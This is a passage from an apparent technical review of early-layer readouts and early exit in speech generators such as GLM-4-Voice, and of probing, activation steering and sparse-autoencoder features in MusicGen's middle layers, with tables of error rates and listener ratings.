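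The same study compared trained and untrained readouts of the word being spoken. In a model built on Qwen2.5, the logit lens ranked the right word among its top ten candidates in at least one layer for 40.8% of words in natural speech. A trained linear probe did so for 88.0%. The probe's task was easier because it chose from about 10,000 common tokens instead of the whole vocabulary, and it was trained on the true words instead of the model's own predictions. Even so, the middle layers evidently contained much more information about the spoken words than the original head could decode.

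### What happened when early codes went back in

In the free-running test, every code came from one fixed layer, while the text tokens still ran through all the layers. The researchers transcribed the speech with a recognizer and computed the word error rate against the text the model had written alongside it. They also asked people to rate how natural the speech sounded.

| Model | Layer that supplied the codes | Word error rate | Predicted rating | Listener rating |
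|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | 40 of 40 | 4.31% | 2.982 | 3.345 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 38 of 40 | 43.60% | 2.662 | 2.083 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 28 of 28 | 1.51% | 3.710 | 3.998 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 25 of 28 | 3.40% | 3.058 | 3.810 |

Exiting GLM-4-Voice at layer 38, which skips just two layers, multiplied the word error rate by ten. Layer 36, which is further from the output, had scored almost as well as the full model when given the correct context. Layer 38's codes were therefore probably good enough, and the damage most likely arose during generation, although the two tests used different layers.

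The researchers suggest that early exit makes the model drift away from the conditions it was trained for. One symptom they noticed was that the model kept producing extra speech after it had spoken the text.

Extra speech raises the word error rate even if every intended word is correct. If a model speaks a ten-word reply perfectly and then adds four words, the word error rate is 40%. The question-answering results are consistent with this. GLM-4-Voice's average score on four test sets, based on its transcribed speech, fell only from 52.37 to 51.48 when the codes came from layer 38, so most of the answers must still have been audible.

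Drift may not be the only reason the model failed to stop. Each training example contains many codes but presumably only one end, so a new head may underestimate the probability of stopping even when the context is correct. The teacher-forced test could not reveal this, because the full model had already fixed the length of the reply. Measuring the probability that the layer-38 head assigns to stopping at the end of a teacher-forced reply would show whether the head has this problem.

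Early exit also leaves the skipped layers without keys and values for some positions. These are vectors that self-attention in each layer uses from the same layer's computation at earlier positions. If speech steps stop at layer 38, layers 39 and 40 have no keys and values for them, but the text steps run through those layers and need them. A teacher-forced readout has all of its keys and values, so the two tests differ in this as well as in the codes in the context.

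### Restoring quality with full-depth steps

The proposed remedy is to run all the layers at regular intervals. In one schedule for GLM-4-Voice, the codes in each chunk come alternately from layers 40 and 36, starting with layer 40. The average depth is 38 layers, so this schedule saves as much computation as taking every code from layer 38.

| Model | Layers that supplied the codes | Word error rate | Predicted rating | Listener rating |
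|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | 38 every time | 43.60% | 2.662 | 2.083 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 40, 36, repeated | 5.36% | 2.950 | 3.345 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 40, 37, 37, repeated | 5.77% | 2.909 | 3.182 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 25 every time | 3.40% | 3.058 | 3.810 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 28, 22, repeated | 1.58% | 3.643 | 3.940 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 28, 22, 22, 28 | 1.51% | 3.668 | 3.977 |

In GLM-4-Voice, alternating between layers 40 and 36 brought the listener rating back to that of the full model, even though layer 36 should produce slightly worse codes than layer 38. This suggests that long unbroken runs of early exits do more harm than the lower quality of individual codes.

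A full-depth step helps by supplying a code from the last layer and by filling the gaps left by the early exits. The model saves the hidden state of each early exit and, at the next full-depth step, runs all the saved states through the upper layers together. This adapts a technique for text models from *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (2023). The early codes stay in the sequence even if the upper layers would now choose different ones. If layer 36 matches the last layer about as often here as it did with teacher forcing, roughly 27% of the codes in the context still differ from what the full model would have chosen at that step. GLM-4-Voice can apparently tolerate that many. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the better codes from that of the filled gaps.

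Exiting only when a head is confident gave mixed results. For GLM-4-Voice, the word error rate was 7.62% at an average depth of 37 layers, far better than when every code came from layer 38. At least a quarter of the codes must have come from beyond layer 36, the earliest exit allowed, so this method also interrupted the early exits. For Step-Audio-2-mini, the word error rate rose to 11.01% and the listener rating fell to 2.807. The average depth was 26.07 and the earliest exit was layer 26, so at least 93% of the codes came from that layer. This result is hard to explain, because taking every code from layer 25 gave a word error rate of only 3.40%. The model may have got stuck repeating itself, since repeated codes are easy to predict and would keep the confidence high.

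### What a naturalness score misses

The predicted ratings are a poor measure of whether the speech has the right words. When the researchers applied the alternating schedule to GLM-4-Voice's text tokens and left its codes at full depth, the average on the four test sets fell from 52.37 to 18.43, with no correct answers on one of them. The predicted rating of the speech was 2.979, almost the same as before. When the early codes came from layer 31 instead of layer 36, the word error rate rose from 5.36% to 8.85%, while the predicted rating went from 2.950 to 2.960.

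Listeners who rate naturalness can miss wrong words too. In *Accelerating Autoregressive Speech Synthesis Inference With Speech Speculative Decoding*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a shallow version of CosyVoice 2 from the lowest two and highest six of its 24 layers, and retrained the two lower layers and the output head. On its own, this version had a word error rate of 16.13%, against 3.67% for the full model. Its automatic naturalness score was almost the same as the full model's (3.95 against 3.96), and 30 listeners rated its naturalness at 3.82 against 3.93, a difference within the margins of error.

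*SPAR-K* reports neither word error rates nor listener ratings for the teacher-forced audio, so the codes from layer 16 may have decoded to natural speech with many wrong words, although the researchers thought it sounded similar to the full model's. GLM-4-Voice's full output also scored only about 3 out of 5, which leaves less room for a decline than a higher score would. The predicted ratings also don't reliably show how large a decline is. When every code came from an earlier layer, GLM-4-Voice's predicted rating fell by 0.32 and its listener rating by 1.26, while Step-Audio-2-mini's fell by 0.65 and 0.19.

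There is no score for speech decoded from random codes to compare with layer 16's. If such speech also scored close to 2.9, layer 16's score would mostly reflect the decoder. A score near 1 would be good evidence that layer 16 contains useful information about the sound.

### Other ways to use fewer layers

Several research groups have made speech generators faster by having a small model propose codes and the full model check them, a method called speculative decoding. In the version by Lin and colleagues, the shallow model proposes three codes at a time. If it gave a proposed code the probability $p$ and the full model gives it $q$, the system keeps the code when a random number between 0 and 1 is below

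$$
\min\!\left(1, \frac{q}{p}\right) + \beta
$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.1$, the chance of keeping the code is 50% under the standard rule ($\beta = 0$) and 90% with $\beta = 0.4$, the value Lin and colleagues chose. Checking reduced the word error rate from 16.13% to 5.70%, and generation was still 1.4 times as fast as with the full model alone. The standard rule should in theory reproduce the full model's behaviour exactly, yet its error rate was 6.34%, so the looser rule cannot be the only cause of the remaining gap to 3.67%.

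Yanuka and colleagues used a draft model made of three layers of LLaSA-8B, trained further on 50,000 hours of speech. The draft model alone had a word error rate of 52.8%. The rate was 11.1% with standard checking by the full model, and 13.8% when the full model accepted or rejected groups of similar codes instead of exact codes. As with the full-depth steps, regular correction by the full model prevented most of the errors that a shallow model makes alone.

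Further training changed the layers of these draft models, so they are not early-layer readouts. Elhoushi and colleagues came closer to early exit in text models with self-speculative decoding, in which a model's early layers propose tokens and its remaining layers check them. *Accelerating Codec-based Speech Synthesis with Multi-Token Prediction and Speculative Decoding* (2024) instead adds heads that predict several future tokens in one step. No published work appears to use early exit or self-speculative decoding in a music generator with several codebooks.

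A speech generator can predict good codes with far fewer layers after enough retraining. In *SPADE*, Nguyen, Kim and colleagues (2025) removed half of CosyVoice 2's 24 layers and trained the rest to imitate the original model. On one test set, the word error rate rose only from 1.43% to 1.59%, and with nine layers it was 1.94%. An unmodified model may still need its last layers because training has spread the computation across all of them.

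Nguyen and colleagues also removed one layer at a time and measured the word error rate. Removing the earliest, central and final layers increased it most. How much a layer changed the direction of its input did not predict its importance well, which is another reason to interpret distances between layers, such as those measured in MusicGen, cautiously.

### Too many differences from MusicGen

It is tempting to conclude that MusicGen's middle layers would also sound fine with trained heads. But the GLM-4-Voice test differs from the MusicGen experiment in several ways at once:

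| | MusicGen, 2024 | GLM-4-Voice, teacher-forced test |
|---|---|---|
| Output heads | Apparently the original ones | One trained for each layer |
| Codes per frame | Four, which must fit together | One |
| Decoder | Rebuilds sound from summed vectors | Generates clean speech to fit the codes |
| Context | Unknown whether correct or fed back | Correct codes |
| Guidance | A short description of the music | The words to be spoken |

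Any of these differences could explain why one model's middle layers produced distortion and the other's produced natural speech. The LLaSA experiments suggest that the flow-matching decoder is not the only source of tolerance, since LLaSA's codes come from an ordinary speech codec and most were still interchangeable with their neighbours. But LLaSA also has a single codebook, so these experiments provide no evidence about mismatched stacks.

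Changing one condition at a time would be more informative. The simplest experiment would be to repeat the teacher-forced test on GLM-4-Voice with its original output head, restricted to speech codes so it could not output text. Because the model, decoder and context would stay the same, any loss of quality would come from the head.

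## What probes and steering find in MusicGen's middle layers

A layer can contain a lot of musical information and still decode to noise, because clean audio requires a complete, consistent set of codes in a form the output heads can use. Researchers have looked for such information in MusicGen without decoding its middle layers to sound. Some train small classifiers, called probes, on the hidden states. Others change the hidden states, run the remaining layers as usual, and check how the music changes.

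### What a probe can show

To build a probe for drums, a researcher feeds MusicGen recordings with and without drums, saves one layer's hidden states, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. MusicGen itself stays frozen. The classifier is often a logistic regression:

$$
p(\text{drums} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}
$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, and training determines the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. If the probe is accurate on new recordings, the layer contains information about whether drums are playing.

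A probe's task is easier than an output head's because the probe is trained on the layer it reads and has two possible answers instead of 2,048. In the earlier toy example, an early layer's value was 1 for code A and −1 for code B, but the head output A only for values above 5. A probe trained on that layer would learn a threshold of 0 and always be right.

An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects. The input codes already contain information about the drums, and a layer may just pass it along. If one component of the layer's output were 1 when drums played and 0 otherwise, and no later layer used it, a probe could detect drums perfectly from that component, but setting it to zero would not change the music.

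### Instruments, notes and chords

Each self-attention block in MusicGen has several attention heads, which run in parallel and are unrelated to the output heads. In *Understanding and Controlling Generative Music Transformers by Probing Individual Attention Heads*, Koo, Wichern and colleagues (2024) trained a separate probe on each attention head's output, which has only 64 components. MusicGen-large has 48 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,536 in total. They cut recordings with a separate track for each instrument into three-second clips and trained the probes on the heads' outputs at each clip's last step. For comparison, they report the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a network trained specifically to recognize instruments.

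| | Vocals | Bass | Drums | Other instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best heads in MusicGen-small | 92.5% | 91.6% | 95.0% | 87.1% |
| Best heads in MusicGen-large | 92.8% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 85.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 97.8% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 93.2% |

These figures come from the best head for each instrument, and heads in the same layer varied considerably. Koo and colleagues show the accuracies by layer only as heat maps without numbers. For emotion, most heads in the earlier layers of MusicGen-large performed fairly evenly, particularly in layer 7, but the best head was in layer 27. Only a few heads could identify the key of a piece.

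A probe can learn to detect an instrument from little data. In a follow-up, *SMITIN*, Koo, Wichern and colleagues (2024) trained probes on ten pairs of clips, about one minute of music. The best probe for each instrument reached 79.1% on average, compared with 85.1% when trained on all the data, several hours per instrument.

In *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?*, Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024) probed each layer as a whole for concepts such as notes and chords. They generated thousands of four-second clips that each isolate one concept, such as a repeated note or a single chord. They then averaged each layer's hidden states over the clip and trained a small two-layer network as the probe. The scores below are accuracies, and the average also includes a comparable score for tempo.

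| Source of the features | Notes | Chord type | Scales | Chord progressions | Average of seven concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen-small, best layer | 0.897 | 0.990 | 0.949 | 0.942 | 0.950 |
| MusicGen-large, best layer | 0.866 | 0.989 | 0.905 | 0.901 | 0.929 |
| Codec encoder, before quantization | 0.729 | 0.879 | 0.383 | 0.330 | 0.701 |
| Standard spectral features | 0.941 | 0.992 | 0.972 | 0.868 | 0.936 |

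In the larger models, the probe scores dropped steeply over the first layers, then rose gradually and dipped slightly near the end. In MusicGen-small, they stayed high in all layers. Vélez Vásquez and colleagues decoded this same model layer by layer and found that instrument scores stayed flat until layer 20. Its early and middle layers evidently contain a good deal of musical information, even though they decode to poor audio. The comparison is indirect, since the probes tested notes and chords in supplied clips, while the decoding experiment tested instruments and genres in MusicGen's own output.

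The spectral features in the last row, which a fixed formula computes from the recording, do about as well as the transformer's hidden states. Much of the probes' success may therefore reflect the input rather than anything MusicGen learned about music. The transformer does seem to make some information easier to extract than it is from the codec's vectors, especially information about scales and chord progressions. Averaging the codec's vectors over time discards their order, while self-attention can record that order in each hidden state before the averaging. This plausibly explains the difference, but the researchers did not test it.

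Ma, Li and Xia (2024), in *Do Music LLMs Learn Symbolic Concepts?*, found a clearer improvement with depth. They probed MusicGen and MERT, a model that analyses music, for pitch and chord root notes, and deeper layers represented both notably more strongly. The two models also retained pitch more than instrument timbre.

### Information that a linear map cannot extract

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. Ma and Xia (2024), in *Exploring the Internal Mechanisms of Music LLMs*, report that the model they studied has difficulty separating chord qualities, such as major and minor, in a linear way. The following made-up states show how this can happen:

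| State | First component | Second component | Chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Major |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | Major |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | Minor |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | Minor |

The product of the two components is 1 for major and −1 for minor, so together they determine the chord. But a linear probe would fail, because no weighted sum of the components with a single threshold can separate the chords.

Probe results suggest that MusicGen-large encodes musical scale nonlinearly. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 0.158 for a linear probe, barely above the 0.143 expected from guessing among seven scales. The two-layer probe used by Wei and colleagues reached 0.905.

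This matters for early-layer readouts because MusicGen's output heads are linear, apart from the normalization before them, and so is the translator that Vélez Vásquez and colleagues proposed. A layer could contain enough information to determine a code and still decode to noise through both. The later layers are nonlinear and could extract information that a linear translator would miss.

Averaging over time also makes probing easier than decoding. Decoding requires four codes at every step, each from a single hidden state. When Zhao and colleagues gave their own type of probe only the clip's last state instead of the average, its accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.734 for notes and from 0.956 to 0.546 for scales. An average over 200 states can therefore provide some information more clearly than any single state does.

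### Swapping activations between prompts

Researchers have to change the information in a layer to find out whether MusicGen uses it. Besides decoding layers to audio, Vélez Vásquez and colleagues ran MusicGen on prompts for one concept, such as guitar, while replacing the values in one block at a time with those from prompts for another, such as piano. Each of MusicGen-small's 24 layers has three blocks (self-attention, cross-attention and fully connected), so there are 72 possible swaps per prompt.

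They used two methods. "Replace" discards a block's output $a$ and inserts the average output over 100 piano prompts. "Adjust" keeps the individual output but shifts it by the difference between the two averages:

$$
a' = a - \bar{a}_{\text{guitar}} + \bar{a}_{\text{piano}}
$$

An audio classifier then scored the clips before and after the change. The measure of success was

$$
\log \frac{\text{odds}(\text{guitar})_{\text{before}}}{\text{odds}(\text{guitar})_{\text{after}}} - \log \frac{\text{odds}(\text{piano})_{\text{before}}}{\text{odds}(\text{piano})_{\text{after}}}
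$$

Suppose a swap lowers the odds of guitar from 0.5 to 0.1 and raises those of piano from 0.05 to 0.06. With natural logarithms, the score is 1.61 + 0.18 = 1.79, and about 90% of it comes from the drop for guitar. In real swaps, the effect on the original concept was also much larger than the effect on the desired one in all three model sizes. The researchers describe their attempts to inject new concepts as unsuccessful.

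Removal is an easier test to pass than insertion because any damage to a clip can make a guitar harder to recognize. The classifier's scores for unrelated sounds also changed far more than they would in an ideal swap, which suggests that general damage to the audio caused some of the removal. Averaging may partly explain why insertion was weak. A hundred piano pieces have different notes at different times, so averaging their activations blurs the details that a convincing piano part needs.

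Swaps worked best in the fully connected blocks. In the attention blocks, they mostly had negative scores with "replace" and small positive scores with "adjust". Changing one instrument into another worked better than changing genres.

Swaps in the last layer had the largest effect and those in the first layer the smallest. The researchers suggest that after an early change, the model still has many layers to compensate for it. A change in the last layer reaches the output heads with no later layer to counteract it, so if they are right, the larger effect does not show that instruments take shape there.

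### Steering tempo, brightness and notes

Other researchers add a direction to the hidden states instead of replacing them, a method called steering. For *Activation Patching for Interpretable Steering in Music Generation* (2025), the researchers used a version of MusicGen that can also take a melody as input, but left the melody empty. They had the language model GPT-o1 write 100 prompts each for fast, slow, bright and dark music. For each layer $\ell$, they subtracted the average hidden state for one set of prompts from the average for the opposite set:

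$$
\Delta_\ell = \mu_\ell^{\text{fast}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{slow}}, \qquad h_\ell' = h_\ell + \lambda \Delta_\ell
$$

The strength $\lambda$ determines how far the state moves. In tests with 50 neutral prompts, directions from layers 10 to 18 had the greatest influence. The version of MusicGen tested has as many parameters as MusicGen-medium, which has 48 layers. If it also has 48 layers, layers 10 to 18 are about 20% to 40% of the way through the network.

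For the final test, the researchers steered music generation on 50 new prompts using the tempo direction from layer 16 and the brightness direction from layer 10, at a strength of 1.25. They measured brightness by the spectral centroid, which is the sound's average frequency, weighted by energy.

| Steered toward | Measure | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Beats per minute | 134.5 | 85.9 |
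| Fast | Beats per minute | 134.5 | 176.0 |
| Dark | Spectral centroid | 1,799 | 1,077 |
| Bright | Spectral centroid | 1,799 | 2,161 |

These effects are large, but they can't be attributed to the middle layers alone, because the researchers added the chosen direction to every layer in the final test. This worked better than giving each layer its own direction, but it means that a direction from layer 16 can also act on the last layer. Sound quality, measured by FAD, got much worse beyond a steering strength of about 1.5.

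Zhao and colleagues derived their directions from probes. They computed the gradient $g_i$ of a probe's answer with respect to each training state, which shows what change in the state would affect the answer most, and combined the gradients into a matrix:

$$
M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top}
$$

The eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue is the direction the probe is most sensitive to overall. Adding this direction to the hidden states of MusicGen-large could push the music toward any of the twelve notes. To check this without using the probes, the researchers also measured whether the target note was the strongest in the finished audio.

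| Steering strength | Probe detects the target note | Target note is strongest in the audio | Fréchet distance from unsteered music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 23.1% | 18.5% | 0.113 |
| 0.30 | 46.1% | 34.5% | 0.130 |
| 0.45 | 68.4% | 52.5% | 0.138 |
| 0.60 | 82.4% | 66.5% | 0.180 |

Naming a note in the text prompt made it the strongest note in 36.0% of clips, while guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. The probe that detected notes best used layer 37.

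Adding directions with equal strength to all 48 layers at every step noticeably degraded the audio. The researchers therefore weighted each layer by its probe's performance and steered at a random 30% of steps. A layer with a normalized score of 0.5 still received about 48% of the full strength, so most layers probably contributed to the effect.

The *SMITIN* experiments provide better evidence about sound quality. Koo and colleagues had MusicGen-large continue three-second recordings while they steered its attention heads to add a missing instrument. They intervened at every fifth step and stopped whenever the probes detected the instrument. The probes detected it in 7.4% of time steps without steering, 12.8% with a text instruction and 23.3% with steering. Listeners rated the quality of the steered music 3.34 out of 5, against 3.35 without steering. An earlier method that intervened at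 every step raised detection to 49.9%, but the music moved further from real recordings. The researchers warn that too much intervention quickly makes the music incoherent.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

All of these experiments start from concepts that the researchers chose. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions, called features, from the hidden states themselves. It approximates each state as a sum of a few of them:

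$$
\hat{h} = b + \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j
$$

Here $d_j$ is a feature's direction, $z_j$ is its strength, $b$ is a constant vector, and $S$ is the small set of active features. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* trained autoencoders on five layers each of MusicGen-small and MusicGen-large, with 32 or 100 active features allowed per state.

The filter kept features that were active in between 1% and 25% of the test clips, 4,697 in total. Some matched familiar categories, such as taiko drums, baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos. Only 170 came from MusicGen-small, including 8 from its layer 12, although ordinary probes score well throughout that model. A low feature count therefore reflects this method and its filter more than how much musical content a layer contains.

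The steering test changed one layer at a time. The researchers generated music for the prompt "Simple melody" with and without an added feature, then used CLAP to check whether the steered clip was closer than the unsteered clip to the feature's ten strongest examples.

| Layer of MusicGen-large | Features that improved the match (100 active) | Features that improved the match (32 active) |
|---|---|---|
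| 24 | 96 of 408 (23.5%) | 44 of 149 (29.5%) |
| 36 | 46 of 131 (35.1%) | 39 of 135 (28.9%) |
| 46 | 27 of 177 (15.3%) | 16 of 71 (22.5%) |

Steering most features did not improve the match, and an arbitrary change could improve it by chance. A listening test gives stronger evidence for the best cases. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips and chose the clip in each set that best matched an example of the target sound. They chose the steered clip in 66 of 100 trials, the unsteered clip in 17, and a clip steered in a random direction in 17. The sets came from the 50 most steerable features, so the test shows that some features can control the music but not how common such features are.

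Layer 46 had the lowest success rates, while the activation swaps worked best at the last layer. The swaps mostly removed sounds, whereas this test required the right sound to appear. A late change may disrupt the output well but leave too little computation to produce a new sound. This explanation is an inference from two experiments with different methods.

### Why a changed middle layer can still produce clean audio

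Steering a layer and decoding it use very different parts of the model. If $G_\ell$ stands for all the layers after layer $\ell$, and $\delta$ for the steering vector, the two procedures are

$$
\text{steering: } \mathrm{Heads}\big(G_\ell(h_\ell + \delta)\big), \qquad \text{early-layer readout: } \mathrm{Heads}(h_\ell)
$$

The normalization before the heads is left out here. In steering, the remaining layers still run and convert the changed state into the form that the heads can use. In the toy example, the upper layers always add 5, and the head chooses A above 5 and B below it:

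| | Early value | Value after the upper layers | Full model's code | Early-layer readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | −1 | 4 | B | B |
| Steered by +2 | 1 | 6 | A | B |

The change at the early layer controls the final output, but the early-layer readout gives B both times.

Steering also requires much less information from the layer. The vector for "fast" is the same at every step and contains no codes. Steering leaves the rest of the hidden state in place, and the remaining layers use it to determine which codes suit a faster piece. Those codes then enter the context and influence later predictions, and the delay pattern lets the model condition each fine code on the coarser codes in the same frame. Clean steered music therefore shows that a direction affects the output, but not that the steered layer already contained the codes.

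Strong enough steering degrades the audio even though every layer runs, probably because the later layers receive hidden states unlike any in their training. The output heads have much the same problem when they decode an early layer. If this explanation is right, unfamiliar hidden states can degrade the audio even when the musical content is present, although errors fed back during generation probably add to the damage.

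### What the labels leave out

Identifying one of twelve notes takes at most 3.6 bits of information. A four-second MusicGen clip has 200 frames of 44 bits each, or 8,800 bits, so even a perfect note probe tests only about 0.04% of the information in the codes. Layer 12 could represent the note, chord, tempo and instruments correctly and still lack the information needed to choose a particular code, such as the fourth one in frame 10.

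Probes also differ from the output heads in that they identify what a recording already contains, while the heads predict what comes next. Identifying a steady drum beat helps with that prediction because the beat will probably continue, but the existing audio is much less useful for predicting the exact texture of the next 20 milliseconds.

Koo and colleagues trained probes to distinguish real music from MusicGen's output, and the probe on the best attention head was right 96.2% of the time. It may have relied on subtle acoustic differences, which would suggest that the model represents finer detail, but it may also have relied on melody or structure. The result does not show at what depth the relevant information appears.

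A direct test would use the codes themselves as the labels, which amounts to a trained readout for each codebook. No such study of a codec-token generator turned up among the work from 2026, which mostly examines other kinds of networks:

| Work | Network | What the researchers looked for |
|---|---|---|
| *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* | RAVE, whose decoder turns continuous vectors into sound | Musical features across 21 decoder layers |
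| *VocalGrad* (2026) | Language models that take audio as input | The layer at which acoustic changes become undecodable |
| *Rethinking Music Tokenization* (2026) | Encoders for music analysis | Key, beat, chords, genre and emotion at each layer |
| *Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* | Stable Audio Open, a diffusion model | Directions for instruments, vocals and genre |

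Their results also suggest that a pattern across layers in one network may not hold in another. In the music encoders, key, beat and chord information peaked in shallow layers, while in MusicGen the representation of pitch and chord roots grew stronger with depth. Steering in Stable Audio Open was strongest at early layers. An encoder can discard acoustic detail as it builds a general description, but MusicGen's last layer has to specify the sound, so there is little reason to expect the same pattern in both.
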